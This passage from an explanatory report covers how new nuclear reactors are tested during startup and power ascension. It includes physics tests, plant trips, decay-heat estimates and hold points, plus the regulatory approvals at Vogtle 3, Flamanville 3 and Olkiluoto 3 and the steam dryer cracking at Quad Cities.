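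The team measures the **boron coefficient**, which is the change in k for each part per million of boron. Analysts use it to calculate how long operators would have before an accidental dilution made the reactor critical. A supplier could mistakenly deliver boron with too little boron-10, the isotope that absorbs most of the neutrons. A chemical test would still show the right boron concentration, but the boron would absorb too few neutrons.

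A **flux map** shows how the neutrons, and therefore the heat, are spread across the core. Engineers compare readings from detectors at many positions inside the core with the calculated pattern. The accident analysis assumes the hottest fuel produces no more than a certain multiple of the average heat. If workers have swapped two assemblies with different enrichments, one area will have too many neutrons and another too few. A control rod left at the wrong height also distorts the pattern. At 3 percent power, a fuel rod producing twice its intended heat still produces far less than it normally would at full power, so the team can find the mistake before it damages anything.

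The map is less reliable at very low power because the detector signal may be too weak. The NRC allows the team to make this measurement at higher power if necessary. A swap between two nearly identical assemblies may also change the map too little to notice, which is one reason to check each assembly during loading.

In a **natural circulation** test, the team at a pressurized-water reactor turns off the coolant pumps while the core supplies a little heat, and checks that water still circulates between the core and the steam generators. At 3 percent power, a 3,400-megawatt reactor produces about 100 megawatts, similar to its decay heat a minute or two after a trip from full power. The test checks the assumption that the fuel will stay cool if the pumps lose electricity. It also checks that boron mixes properly in the slow-moving water. Gas trapped at a high point, or an obstruction in a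 pipe, could weaken the flow. Instead of running the test, the owner may compare the plant's flow measurements with those from a similar reference plant.

The team also does rod drop tests in this phase if it has not yet done them at operating temperature. Other low-power tests cover equipment that needed more heat than the pumps could supply, such as steam-driven emergency pumps. The team also checks that the instruments for very low neutron levels overlap with those for the next range, because a gap would leave operators without a reading as power rose. Radiation surveys start in this phase because the core now produces radiation that workers can measure outside the vessel.

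Operators also run many of the physics tests at existing plants after refueling, because each new load of fuel can bring the same mistakes. The *Vogtle Nuclear Plant Unit 2 Cycle 3 Startup Test Report*, from an older reactor at the site, covers rod drop times, criticality, the temperature coefficient, boron concentration and rod worth after one refueling.

This phase can be short. Georgia Power's *Vogtle Unit 3 reaches initial criticality* (2023) announced the plant's first chain reaction on March 6, 2023. The next day, Southern Nuclear wrote to the NRC that initial criticality and the low-power tests were complete, as its license required. Gleaves (2023), in *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant ~ Unit 3 Combined License*, acknowledged the letter for the agency and said no official response was necessary.

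### Why zero power says little about cooling

Engineers say a reactor is at "zero power" when it is critical but produces too little heat to warm itself noticeably, which can be less than a kettle produces. The chain reaction behaves almost the same way as at higher power if the temperatures and materials are the same, so measuring rod worth, the boron coefficient and the flux pattern at zero power can be a good test of the core calculations.

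Cooling, however, can't be fully tested at zero power because the core produces too little heat. A core producing 1 kilowatt would take more than a day to warm 300 tonnes of water by a tenth of a degree. A reactor could pass every zero-power test with a blocked coolant channel or a steam generator that barely worked. The same limit applies to the zero-power demonstrations of new reactor designs in 2026.

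The physics of the core changes once the reactor makes substantial heat. The fuel becomes much hotter than the water around it, and uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons when it is hot. The pumps cannot reproduce this temperature difference because they heat the whole circuit evenly. Xenon-135, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, also builds up over a day or two at power. Both effects lower k, so operators must compensate with the rods or the boron.

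At 5 percent power, the reactor produces enough heat to test some of the cooling equipment, but the fuel is still far from its limits. One limit is how much heat the water can carry away from a fuel rod before a layer of steam forms on the metal and insulates it. A flux map at low power can show which rods will be hottest, but engineers need measurements at higher power to confirm how close those rods come to that limit.

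## Raising power in steps: what is tested at each level

Power ascension begins once the owner has approved the results of the low-power tests. The NRC wants operators to hold the reactor at plateaus of about 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent power for major testing, with a few tests at other levels.

Vogtle 3 stopped at 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent power, according to Georgia Power's *Twenty-ninth Semi-annual Vogtle Construction Monitoring Report* (2023). Operators connected the generator to the grid on April 1, 2023 and reached full power on May 29. The next two months included a planned maintenance outage. On July 28, Coleman (2023) told the NRC in *Combined License (COL) License Condition 2.D.(5)(d) Completion of Power Ascension Tests* that the tests were complete, and the plant entered commercial operation on July 31.

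### The tests by power level

Some tests measure the plant while it runs steadily, and others deliberately disturb it. Several involve feedwater, the water that pumps return to the steam generators (or to the reactor vessel in a boiling-water reactor) after it passes through the turbine as steam. Heaters warm it on the way. The levels below come from the NRC's guide.

| Power level | Measurements at steady power | Deliberate disturbances |
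|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | – | Loss of the turbine generator and all outside power; shutdown from outside the control room (at 10% of generator load or more) |
| 25, 50, 75 and 100% | Power distribution and margins to fuel limits; effect of power on k; thermal power and instrument calibration; water chemistry; plant computer; steam and feedwater systems | Sudden and gradual changes in electrical load |
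| 25%, additional tests | Detection of damaged fuel (again at 100%); equipment that removes decay heat (before power exceeds 25%) | Opening and closing of relief valves, turbine valves and main steam isolation valves |
| 50%, additional tests | Radiation surveys, ventilation, and systems that support safety equipment (all again at 100%) | One control rod fully inserted, then returned to its group; loss of feedwater heating |
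| 75%, additional tests | – | Control of swings in xenon (75–85%, pressurized-water reactors) |
| 90% | – | Loss of feedwater heating, repeated |
| 100%, additional tests | Cooling of the radiation shielding | Turbine trip; coolant pump trip; closure of all main steam isolation valves; full load rejection |

If the NRC doesn't specify a power level for a test, the team should run it at the lowest practical one. Some data also come from unplanned events. For instance, whenever the reactor trips during this phase, the team uses the recordings to check that the control rods dropped in time.

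### Measurements at every plateau

The team needs to know how much heat the core is producing. The protection system relies on neutron detectors outside the reactor vessel because they respond almost instantly, but they count only the few neutrons that leak out. The signal also changes with the position of the control rods and the temperature of the water between the core and the detector. The team therefore calculates thermal power separately, from a heat balance on the steam generators:

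Q = m(h₂ − h₁)

Here m is the flow of feedwater in kilograms per second, h₁ is the heat content of each kilogram going in, and h₂ is its heat content when it leaves as steam. If 850 kilograms of feedwater enter every second and each gains 2 megajoules, the steam generators are receiving 1,700 megawatts, which is 50 percent power for a 3,400-megawatt reactor. All of that heat comes from the core, except for a small contribution from the coolant pumps.

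If the neutron detectors read 48 percent when the true power is 50 percent, the team recalibrates them. Otherwise, an automatic trip set at 70 percent would not shut the reactor down until the true power reached about 73 percent.

Just before each climb to a new plateau, operators raise the trip setting to no more than 20 percent above that level, or less if the plant's license conditions require it. If the 20 percent refers to full power, the highest setting for a climb to 50 percent is 70 percent, so the trip would stop a runaway increase well below full power.

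The team remaps the neutron flux, since the pattern may differ from the one at 3 percent power once the fuel is hot. They look for leaks from the reactor coolant system, including leaks through the steam generator tubes into the second water circuit, and for radioactivity where there should be none. Under the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, workers measure gamma and neutron radiation outside the shielding at all four main plateaus, although the NRC's guide suggests doing so only at 50 and 100 percent power. They measure the temperature of the concrete around hot pipes only at full power.

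### Disturbing the plant on purpose

The mildest disturbance is a load swing. On an AP1000, the team changes the generator's output by 10 percent as fast as possible, at 30, 75 and 100 percent power. The automatic controls have to bring pressures, temperatures and water levels back into range without help from the operators. Engineers then compare the response with their analysis and adjust the controls if necessary before going to the next plateau.

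**Loss of outside power.** A nuclear plant's pumps run on electricity, normally from the plant's own generator or the grid. In this test, the plant loses both. The AP1000's operators first disconnect the plant from the grid and run it at minimum power, so that it supplies only itself, then trip the turbine. The reactor must trip, and two standby diesel generators must start and power equipment in the right order. Meanwhile, batteries must power their own circuits without interruption.

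The NRC suggests running the loss-of-power test at 10 to 20 percent power. Its *Initial Test Program and Operational Programs Integrated Inspection Report* (2023) lists loss-of-power tests at Vogtle 3 on the 25 and 50 percent plateaus. The reactor may have been at a different power level when the turbine tripped, because a plateau is also a stage in the schedule and the AP1000 procedure calls for minimum power.

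**Remote shutdown.** Fire or smoke could force operators out of the control room, so they must show they can shut the plant down from somewhere else. The NRC wants them to do it with the smallest crew allowed on a shift. On an AP1000 at 10 to 20 percent power, they transfer control to a separate workstation, shut the reactor down, keep it hot and stable for at least 30 minutes, and then cool the plant by at least 50°F (28°C). They have a procedure ready to hand control back if something goes wrong. NRC inspectors watched this test at Vogtle 3 and had no findings.

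**Loss of feedwater heating.** When a feedwater heater stops working, colder water reaches the steam generators and cools the reactor coolant, which tends to raise the core's power. The AP1000's team tests this by cutting off steam to one heater at 50 percent power and again at 90 percent. The plant must keep running without a reactor or turbine trip. Starting the second test at 90 percent instead of 100 leaves room for power to rise.

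**Turbine trip and plant trip.** After a turbine trip, valves cut off steam to the turbine within a fraction of a second, and the heat has to go elsewhere. Steam dump valves send steam past the turbine to the condenser, which turns it back into water. For the AP1000's plant trip from full power, the team opens the generator's main circuit breaker. This removes the turbine's electrical load, so the turbine speeds up briefly. It may not exceed 108 percent of its rated speed, which is 1,944 revolutions per minute for a turbine rated at 1,800. The dump valves should keep the pressure low enough that the safety valves stay closed.

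The **full load rejection** test is harder for the control systems because the reactor has to keep running. The team opens a breaker between the plant and the grid, and the generator goes from supplying about 1,100 megawatts to supplying only the plant's own equipment. An AP1000 passes if the reactor does not trip, the steam generator relief valves and pressurizer safety valves stay closed, and the turbine then runs steadily at the small remaining load.

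The steam dump valves cannot take all the steam from a core at full power, so after a large loss of load a rapid power reduction system drops some of the control rods. The team at Vogtle 3 tested that system separately with a simulated loss of load, and NRC inspectors reviewed the results. A real load rejection at full power should not be the only test of whether the system works.

### Why the tests come in this order

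The order of the tests follows the NRC's rule that plant safety should never depend entirely on untested equipment. Westinghouse's version in the *AP1000 Design Control Document* omits "entirely", which makes it impossible to follow literally. For instance, the main steam isolation valves have never closed at full flow when the plant first climbs to 100 percent power, so it matters that the team has already tested the equipment that would protect the plant if those valves failed.

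By the time of an AP1000's load rejection test, the team has measured how fast the control rods drop and simulated a turbine trip below 10 percent power to check the steam dump valves. They have also tested the controls with smaller load changes at 30 and 75 percent power. Westinghouse also requires them to finish testing the control and protection systems and install the final settings. The main thing still unproven is how everything works together at full power. If the controls respond badly, the test would fail, but the reactor can trip and the relief valves can release the steam, so the plant should remain safe.

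The loss-of-power test comes early for the same reason. It cuts off the normal electricity supply to the cooling pumps, so the plant depends on its standby equipment and on natural circulation. At low power the core has little decay heat, so operators would have more time to act if a diesel generator failed to start.

Some tests, such as the one for xenon swings, need a higher power level to produce a useful result. When power falls in one part of a large core, xenon builds up there for several hours and pushes power further toward the other part, and later the pattern reverses. These swings are stronger at high power, so the NRC suggests testing for them at 75 to 85 percent power. It suggests 50 percent for the test with one rod fully inserted. The rod pushes power into the rest of the core, so Westinghouse runs this test between 30 and 50 percent to keep all the fuel within its limits.

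The NRC also bans tests in conditions that nobody has analyzed, or that fall outside the assumptions of the plant's accident analysis. An accident could begin during a test, and if the team has switched off a pump that the analysis assumes is running, nobody knows whether the remaining equipment could handle it. The NRC wants tests at the extremes of normal operation, such as running with the fewest pumps allowed, but only if the owner intends to run the plant that way.

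The 1986 Chernobyl accident began during a test that broke this principle. Operators wanted to find out whether a slowing turbine could power the pumps until the diesel generators took over. They had planned to start at 700 megawatts of heat or more, but went ahead at about 200, where that type of reactor was unstable, with most of the control rods withdrawn and the emergency core cooling switched off. Low power did not make the test safe, although the reactor differed from a new plant at startup because its core was full of fission products after more than two years of operation.

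### How low power limits harm

In a reactor that is stable at low power, the main benefit is that there is less decay heat to remove after a trip. Engineers can estimate it with the Way–Wigner formula:

P/P₀ = 0.0622[t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P is the decay heat, P₀ is the power before shutdown, T is how long the reactor ran at that power, and t is the time since shutdown, with both times in seconds.

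One hour after shutdown, a 3,400-megawatt core that has run at full power for a year produces about 34 megawatts of decay heat, or 1 percent of its full power. In the formula, t is 3,600 seconds and T is about 31.6 million seconds, so the bracketed terms are 0.194 and 0.032, and their difference multiplied by 0.0622 is 0.0101. If the core has run for only five days at 25 percent power, T is 432,000 seconds and P₀ is 850 megawatts. The terms are then 0.194 and 0.075, and the decay heat is about 6 megawatts.

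| Operation before shutdown | Decay heat after one hour | Decay heat after one day |
|---|---|---|
| One year at 100% | 34 MW | 15 MW |
| Five days at 100% | 25 MW | 6.6 MW |
| Five days at 25% | 6 MW | 1.6 MW |

One hour after shutdown, a new core's decay heat is lower mainly because the core ran at lower power rather than for less time. Five days at full power leave about three-quarters as much decay heat at that point as a year does. A day later, the length of the run matters more, because the short-lived fission products have decayed and the new core has accumulated few long-lived ones.

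If all normal cooling failed, 34 megawatts of heat would boil away about 15 kilograms of water per second at atmospheric pressure, while 6 megawatts would boil away less than 3. At 6 megawatts, operators would have roughly five times as long to restore cooling before the water level fell to the top of the fuel.

These figures are approximate. Way and Wigner introduced the first method for estimating decay heat, but engineers now usually add up the contributions of individual fission products, according to *Beta-decay studies for applied and basic nuclear physics* (2020). Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* notes that published constants for such formulas differ by several percent and that the results tend to be too high, though within a factor of two for spent fuel. The laboratory could not find the formula in the articles usually cited for it. An error in the constant would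 change every figure in the table by the same proportion, so the comparison between a new core and an old one is more reliable than the individual figures in megawatts.

A new core also contains less radioactive material that could escape. Five days at 25 percent power produce as much energy as a day and a quarter at full power. Cesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years, builds up almost in proportion to the energy produced, so the core would then contain roughly one three-hundredth as much as after a year at full power. Iodine-131 has a half-life of only eight days and levels off after a few weeks at constant power, so the core would contain about one-eleventh as much as after a year at full power.

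Repairs are easier partly because the steel near the core contains less cobalt-60, which builds up as the reactor runs and emits gamma rays for years. If the repair requires opening the reactor, the fuel also needs less cooling during the work.

### Comparing the response with the prediction

Before each disturbance, engineers calculate how the plant's power, pressures, temperatures and water levels should change. The NRC wants these predictions to use real or expected values, such as measured flow rates, how the pumps actually slow down, the properties of a new core, and the plant's state at the time of the test.

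Accident analyses use conservative values, so they would poorly predict what happens in a test. For example, analysts may assume that the pumps deliver less water than they really do and that power is slightly above its licensed maximum.

Suppose the team trips the turbine at full power, with the reactor coolant at its normal pressure of 2,250 pounds per square inch. The accident analysis gives a peak of 2,700, just under the limit of 2,750. The realistic prediction is a peak of 2,330, and the team measures 2,480. That is 220 pounds below the peak in the accident analysis, but the pressure rose almost three times as much as the engineers expected. The steam dump valves may have opened late, or the spray that lowers pressure in the pressurizer may be too weak. If nobody finds the cause, the same fault could make a real accident worse than the analysis predicts.

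A peak of 2,270 would also need an explanation, even though it looks safer than the prediction, because it could mean that some equipment is not working properly. A relief valve might have opened too early, or a slow sensor might have missed the true peak.

Engineers couldn't solve this by always predicting the worst case, because the worst value for one event may be the best for another. If k falls strongly as the water warms, power drops quickly when a turbine trip heats the water. But when a broken steam pipe suddenly cools the water, the same property makes power rise. Analysts therefore assume a weak effect for the turbine trip and a strong one for the broken pipe. The real core has only one value at a time, and a realistic prediction uses that value.

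A model can make a correct prediction at 50 percent power and still be wrong at 100, because two errors that cancel each other out at the lower level may not do so at the higher one. A model that works for one purpose can also fail for another. For example, *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (2026) reports that some simplified lists of radioactive decays, developed for studying operating cores, do not properly capture the heat after shutdown.

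Some comparisons use steady conditions. Once an AP1000 has been at full power long enough for xenon to level off, the team measures how much boron keeps k at exactly 1. They correct the result for rod position, water temperature and any remaining change in xenon, then compare it with the prediction. If the difference is within the design limit, they may shift the predicted curve for the rest of the fuel's life to match the measurement. They must explain a larger difference, because shifting the curve would hide the problem.

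### What the last plateau can predict about the next

Many properties of a reactor change smoothly with power, so measurements at one plateau can show whether the next will be safe. The NRC wants the team to extrapolate two margins in particular, one to the maximum heat from each meter of fuel rod and the other to the point where a layer of steam would insulate the rod. The team should extrapolate beyond the next plateau to its trip setting, because power could rise that far before the control rods dropped.

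In a hypothetical core, the average fuel rod produces 18 kilowatts per meter at full power, and no point may exceed 45. At 50 percent power the average is 9, and the flux map shows one spot at 2.8 times that, or about 25 kilowatts per meter. At the next plateau, 75 percent, that spot would produce about 38. But with the trip set at 95 percent, it could reach 48 before the reactor tripped. The team should stop at 50 percent and find out why that spot is so hot, even though it has not exceeded any limit.

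Extrapolating in a straight line is good enough for this rough estimate, but not for the margin before a steam layer forms on the fuel rods. As power rises, each rod gives off more heat and the water around it gets hotter and can absorb less, which both shrink the margin. The distribution of power in the core also changes as the fuel heats up and xenon accumulates. Engineers therefore extrapolate with a model of the core and check the result with a new flux map at the next level.

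Temperatures are simpler because, with constant coolant flow, the rise in water temperature across the core is nearly proportional to power. A rise of 54°F (30°C) at 75 percent power should become about 72°F (40°C) at full power. Under the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, the team uses this extrapolation at 75 percent to set the temperature instruments, then checks them against measurements at or near 100 percent. The team also adjusts the planned coolant temperature to get the right steam pressure at full power, and checks it again at 90 and 100 percent.

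Other effects can be absent at one plateau and severe at the next. One of them is acoustic resonance in the steam pipes. When steam flows past the opening of a closed side pipe, such as one leading to a safety valve, it forms a regular series of small eddies, much as blowing across a bottle does. Their frequency depends on the speed of the steam:

f = S × U/d

U is the steam's speed, d is the diameter of the opening, and S is a number that depends on the shape, often around 0.4. The side pipe has a natural frequency of c/(4L), where c is the speed of sound in the steam and L is the pipe's length. If the two frequencies match, the sound waves and the eddies strengthen each other, and the pressure swings can grow large enough to crack metal.

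A side pipe 0.8 meters long and 0.15 meters wide has a natural frequency of about 153 cycles per second if sound travels at 490 meters per second. The eddies reach that frequency when the steam moves at about 57 meters per second. If the steam's speed is 62 meters per second at full power and roughly proportional to power, the resonance occurs at about 93 percent power. At 75 percent, the eddies form only 124 times a second and the pipe may be almost silent, so measurements at 25, 50 and 75 percent may give no sign of the resonance.

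Engineers can calculate in advance which flow speeds will cause resonance, but small differences in a pipe's shape can shift those speeds. The NRC therefore wants the team to check for resonance at every main power plateau. In a boiling-water reactor, the pressure waves from resonance can damage the steam dryer, a large metal structure above the core that removes water droplets from the steam.

Even without sound waves, the tubes in a steam generator can suddenly begin to shake much more violently above a certain flow speed, because each tube's movement changes the flow around its neighbors. A control system that is stable at one power level can also oscillate at another, since the same valve movement has a different effect when more water is flowing. On an AP1000, the team disturbs the steam generator's water level controls at about 30, 75 and 90 percent power to see whether they settle.

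A resonance at 87 percent power could begin and end between the 75 and 100 percent plateaus, so a team that measured only at the plateaus might miss it. The plant would still pass through that range every time it moved between them. The NRC wants the team to monitor vibration inside the reactor during changes in power as well as at steady levels. If the data indicate that a pipe or component might reach its structural limit, the operators should reduce power to an acceptable level, and engineers must show that the part can withstand the load before the operators resume raising power.

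## Hold points: who decides, on what evidence

The NRC asks the owner of a pressurized-water reactor to set hold points at about 25, 50 and 75 percent power, at a minimum. At each one, designated people or groups must approve the test results before the owner raises power again. In a boiling-water reactor, power depends on how fast pumps push water through the core as well as on the control rods, so the owner defines each hold point by a combination of power and flow.

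### What the reviewers look at

The test team first reviews the results and judges whether testing can continue. The NRC wants the team to consider how the plant behaved as a whole, as well as whether each test met its acceptance criteria. An unplanned transient, an unexplained unevenness in the flux map or a water level that keeps oscillating could each be a reason to wait. The team also checks whether radiation doses to workers and the public, and the radioactivity in the air and water leaving the plant, are within legal limits. Managers must then approve the increase in power.

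At this point the NRC asks only for "preliminary evaluations", including the extrapolated fuel margins for the next level. A full analysis of every recording could take weeks. But without one, engineers may find a problem in the data from 50 percent power when the reactor is already at 75 percent. The reviewers therefore have to know which results the next step depends on and finish analyzing those first.

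### When a test fails

Suppose a steam dump valve has to open within 3 seconds but takes 3.6. The operators hold power where it is, or reduce it if the plant already depends on that valve. If mechanics find a sticking part, they replace it and the team repeats the test. The team may also have to repeat earlier tests, because a valve that opens faster can change how the pressure controls behave.

Engineers could instead accept the valve as it is if they rerun the pressure calculation with an opening time of 3.8 seconds and find that the peak is still well below the limit. This can be reasonable, since designers often choose a round number that is stricter than the plant needs. But it is also the easiest way to explain away a failed test, particularly when a repair would take a week and a calculation takes an afternoon.

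The NRC's main safeguard is a written record. The owner's startup report should describe the faults the tests exposed and how the owner corrected them, and justify accepting any equipment that did not perform as predicted or required. But owners usually write this report after testing has ended, so it does little to stop a bad decision at 50 percent power. The NRC also wants the plant's main designers to help set the acceptance criteria, which makes it harder for a test team to relax them on its own.

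Startup programs for General Electric's boiling-water reactors sort test criteria into two levels before testing begins. If a result fails a Level 1 criterion, the operators must put the plant in a condition that earlier tests have shown to be safe. They may continue only with tests that suit that condition, and they must solve the problem and then repeat the failed test. A Level 2 failure does not necessarily change the schedule. Engineers investigate it and often only need to adjust a controller or correct how they took the measurement.

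In the test of the water level controls, for example, the team changes the level setting slightly and watches the water level swing above and below the new setting. The Level 1 criterion is that the swings must not grow, and the Level 2 criterion is that each swing should be no more than a quarter as large as the one before.

| First swing | Next swing | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 2 cm | 0.25 | Passes both levels |
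| 8 cm | 5 cm | 0.63 | Fails Level 2: investigate and adjust |
| 8 cm | 9 cm | 1.13 | Fails Level 1: hold, fix and retest |

A controller with a ratio of 0.63 is sluggish, but the water level settles. With a ratio of 1.13, the level would swing further each time until it tripped the reactor. If engineers decide in advance which failures stop the program, nobody has to argue about it while the plant is running. This requires them to have set each criterion at the right level.

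### Three kinds of permission at Vogtle

A new US reactor needs other permissions besides the owner's plateau reviews. Starting up Vogtle 3 and 4 also required a finding by the NRC and a series of written notices from the operator, Southern Nuclear.

**The NRC's finding** comes before fuel loading. Under section 52.103(g) of the regulations (reproduced in FindLaw, 2025), the operator may not run the plant until the NRC finds that the plant meets the acceptance criteria in its combined license (the ITAAC). The NRC must publish a notice at least 180 days before the planned fuel loading, and people whose interests the plant may affect then have 60 days to request a hearing. They must show that the plant has failed or will fail a criterion, and what the safety consequences would be.

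The NRC's *Finding That the Acceptance Criteria in the Combined License Are Met* (2022) took effect for Vogtle 3 on August 3, 2022. It is one sentence long, apart from the date and legal references. According to Utility Dive, Georgia Power then noted that Southern Nuclear needed no further NRC findings to load fuel or begin the startup sequence.

Before each step, Section 2.D of each unit's license required Southern Nuclear to perform the tests, evaluate the results and give the NRC **written notice** that it had completed them successfully. Permission for that step took effect "upon submission" of the notice. NRC's *Attachment to License Amendment No. 167 to Facility Combined License No. NPF-92* contains the wording for Vogtle 4.

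| Tests that Southern Nuclear reported complete | What the notice allowed | Date for Vogtle 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Precritical tests | Criticality and up to 5% power | March 2, 2023 |
| Initial criticality and low-power tests | Up to 100% power, only for power ascension testing | March 7, 2023 |
| Power ascension tests | Steady operation at up to 100% power | July 28, 2023 |

Conditions 2.D.(3) to 2.D.(5) require these tests and notices. A separate condition, 2.D.(6), covers steady operation at full power. So for two months after Vogtle 3 reached 100 percent power on May 29, 2023, it was allowed to run at that level only for testing.

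Southern Nuclear did not have to wait for a reply before taking Vogtle 3 above 5 percent power. It emailed its second notice at 3:18 p.m. on March 7. *Completion of Initial Criticality and Low-Power Tests* (Gleaves, 2023) shows that the NRC's project manager acknowledged the notice at 4:51, but the company already had permission by then. The last notice for Vogtle 4 arrived on the evening of Friday, April 26, 2024. Gleaves (2024) told colleagues that Sunday, in *SNC Notification Received of Vogtle Unit 4*, partly because the notice also started the plant's annual license fees.

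The notices contain little evidence. Coleman's letter on the power ascension tests at Vogtle 3 says they were successful but gives no measurements. The license also leaves some room for judgment about what counts as success. Southern Nuclear had to confirm that the results were within the predicted range "or otherwise confirm that the tested systems perform their specified functions". The second option covers cases such as a valve that is slower than predicted but that engineers accept after a new calculation.

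Even so, the conditions are stricter than the ones the NRC's staff first proposed. The license has the operator send its first startup notice before taking the reactor critical, rather than afterward as in the draft in NRC's *Post Combined License Activities*. The draft would also have allowed steady operation at full power, not just testing, as soon as the low-power tests were complete.

**The operator's own reviews** were the only hold points between 5 and 100 percent power, the range in which most tests that disturb the whole plant take place. The license covered this range in a single step. Southern Nuclear decided when to leave each plateau and when to restart after the reactor's unplanned trips.

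The license did require the company to report any violation of the startup conditions within 24 hours. The company had 30 days to report changes to the test program that didn't need NRC approval. NRC's *Combined License* shows that the agency has since deleted the testing conditions from the Vogtle 4 license because they had served their purpose, leaving only the limit of 3,400 megawatts.

### What the inspectors do

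NRC inspectors are at the plant during fuel loading and startup testing. When the NRC authorized fuel loading at Vogtle 3, it promised that its resident inspectors would "keep a close eye" on both. Inspectors read selected procedures, watch parts of the tests, check that the owner has evaluated the results, and independently examine the results of some important tests. They do not approve the procedures, and the plant can leave a plateau without their signature. If they see something dangerous, the NRC can order the plant to stop.

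The inspectors examine a sample of the tests. Suppose a program has 100 tests, two of which have errors that the owner missed, and inspectors examine 20 at random. The chance that they pick neither of the faulty tests is about 64 percent. In practice they choose the tests that matter most for safety, so they should find serious errors more often than random sampling would, provided the errors are where they expect them.

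### Regulators that have to agree

In France and Finland, the regulator must also consent to some of the later steps. Flamanville 3 in Normandy and Olkiluoto 3 in Finland are EPRs, a European pressurized-water design that supplies about 1,600 megawatts of electricity.

The French regulator, ASN, authorized fuel loading at Flamanville 3 on May 7, 2024. Its *Décision no 2024-DC-0780 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 7 mai 2024* (2024) required the owner, EDF, to obtain ASN's agreement before first criticality, before exceeding 25 percent power and before exceeding 80 percent. The hold at 25 percent is mainly to check the calibration of the reactor's protection system, according to ASN's *Principales étapes suivant la mise en service du réacteur EPR de Flamanville*. By 80 percent, EDF would have run most of the tests, so the regulator could compare the plant with its safety case.

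EDF had to send much more than a notice. To go above 80 percent, it needed to submit:

- the test results, with any reservations that reviewers had recorded
- the tests it still had to run or analyze
- temporary devices installed in the plant, and significant modifications
- every known fault in important equipment that it had not fully corrected, with a deadline and a reason why the plant could run safely in the meantime

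The list of uncorrected faults is probably the most useful item, because a reviewer who sees only the tests that passed can easily miss six small faults that all affect the same cooling system. EDF had to send a first version of this file after the tests at 60 percent power and update it after those at 80 percent, which gave the regulator time to ask questions before EDF was waiting for an answer.

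Even after ASN had agreed to first criticality, EDF would have to apply again if a new problem arose and ASN considered the repairs significant. The same applied if EDF later shut the reactor down to correct faults found during startup tests. EDF also had to report to ASN at least weekly until the reactor first reached full power, and to the public and a local information commission at least monthly.

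ASN merged with France's technical safety institute at the start of 2025 and became ASNR, which made the last two decisions.

| Step at Flamanville 3 | EDF's request | Regulator's consent | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First criticality | August 30, 2024 | September 2, 2024 | Critical on September 3, 2024 |
| Above 25% power | January 21 or 28, 2025 | January 31, 2025 | Above 25% in April 2025 |
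| Above 80% power | December 2, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | Full power on December 14, 2025 |

The request for criticality followed a report from the internal EDF commission responsible for deciding whether the test results were acceptable (ASN, 2024). The regulator's own documents give different dates for the second request. ASNR's *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2025-006997* (2025) cites a letter of January 28, while ASNR's *Flamanville EPR* (2025) gives January 21, with additions on January 29. EDF revised its third request on December 8 and added to it on December 11, according to ASNR's *Décision nº CODEP-DCN-2025-076625* (2025). The reactor reached full power at 11:37 on a Sunday morning, less than two days after the consent, according to World Nuclear News' *Flamanville EPR reaches full power* (2025).

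Finland's regulator, STUK, split the power increase into more stages. On December 16, 2021, it allowed the owner, TVO, to make Olkiluoto 3 critical and run low-power tests, according to TVO's *The Olkiluoto 3 plant unit has been granted permission for startup* (2021). TVO needed separate permissions to go beyond 5, 30 and 60 percent power, according to the European Nuclear Society's *STUK Has Granted TVO The Permission For Startup Olkiluoto-3* (2021). TVO obtained all three before the reactor reached full power on September 30, 2022.

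STUK based its first permission on the results of the commissioning tests, which included repeat tests of systems that TVO had modified, according to World Nuclear News' *TVO cleared to start up OL3 reactor*. After granting permission, STUK still planned to check the plant's readiness just before criticality, NucNet reported. At 60 percent power, STUK's project manager, Essi Vanhanen, said that the tests so far had shown the reactor operating safely. STUK's inspectors would watch the rest of the power increase on site, according to a notice republished by SNEPC, a nuclear policy center at Seoul National University.

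### The steam dryers at Quad Cities

The Quad Cities plant in Illinois shows what can go wrong when everyone approves a power increase without anyone having measured the right thing. Its two boiling-water reactors started up in the early 1970s. In December 2001 the NRC allowed the plant's owner, Exelon, to raise each reactor's maximum power by 17.8 percent, from 2,511 to 2,957 megawatts of heat. Such an increase, called a power uprate, resembles the last part of a power ascension because it takes the plant to levels at which it has never run.

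Unit 2 began running at the higher power in March 2002. Within about three months, its operators noticed unusual readings and more moisture in the steam. They shut the reactor down in July and found that a cover plate had broken off the steam dryer above the core. Workers fitted a thicker plate. In 2003 the same dryer cracked in another place, and a piece of the dryer in Unit 1 broke off.

A loose piece of a steam dryer could lodge in a main steam isolation valve, which has a safety function, and stop it from closing. The dryer can therefore affect safety even though it does not itself cool the core or shut the reactor down.

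The main cause was acoustic resonance in the short pipes that lead to the safety and relief valves. At the higher power, it grew strong enough to crack the dryer. There had been little sign of the problem in nearly thirty years of operation at the old power level. Exelon replaced both dryers in 2005 and later attached devices to the valve pipes to damp the resonance.

The strongest waves came about 155 times a second, or more than 13 million times a day. Metal fatigue can take hundreds of millions of cycles to produce a visible crack, so a dryer might survive a one-day hold at full power and fail two months later. The team therefore needed to measure the stress at hold points and compare it with a limit, because waiting for damage would take too long.

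### Limits for Vermont Yankee

The NRC required this kind of measurement in March 2006, when it approved a 20 percent uprate at the Vermont Yankee plant, from 1,593 to 1,912 megawatts. The owner, Entergy, had 32 strain gauges on the main steam pipes. These sensors detect tiny changes in a pipe's size as pressure waves pass through it, and engineers used them to estimate the forces on the dryer. The operators had to check the gauges every hour as they raised power above the old limit.

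Entergy also had to hold power for 24 hours at 105, 110 and 115 percent of the old limit (about 1,673, 1,752 and 1,832 megawatts). At each hold, it inspected the plant, evaluated the dryer and sent the evaluation to the NRC. It could not raise power again until 96 hours after the NRC's project manager confirmed receipt. The three holds therefore added at least 15 days to the power increase.

Entergy's monitoring plan used two levels of limits, much like a startup program. The Level 1 limit for the pressure waves was meant to keep the calculated stress in the dryer below 13,600 pounds per square inch, low enough that the steel should last indefinitely. Level 2 was 80 percent of that, or 10,880. The plan also limited moisture in the steam to 0.35 percent for Level 1 and 0.30 percent for Level 2, since a cracked dryer lets more water through.

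At Level 2, the operators had to stop raising power until engineers had shown that it could rise further without reaching Level 1. At Level 1, they had to return within two hours to a power level that had already proved acceptable. This was stricter than the usual startup practice, in which a Level 2 failure need not interrupt anything.

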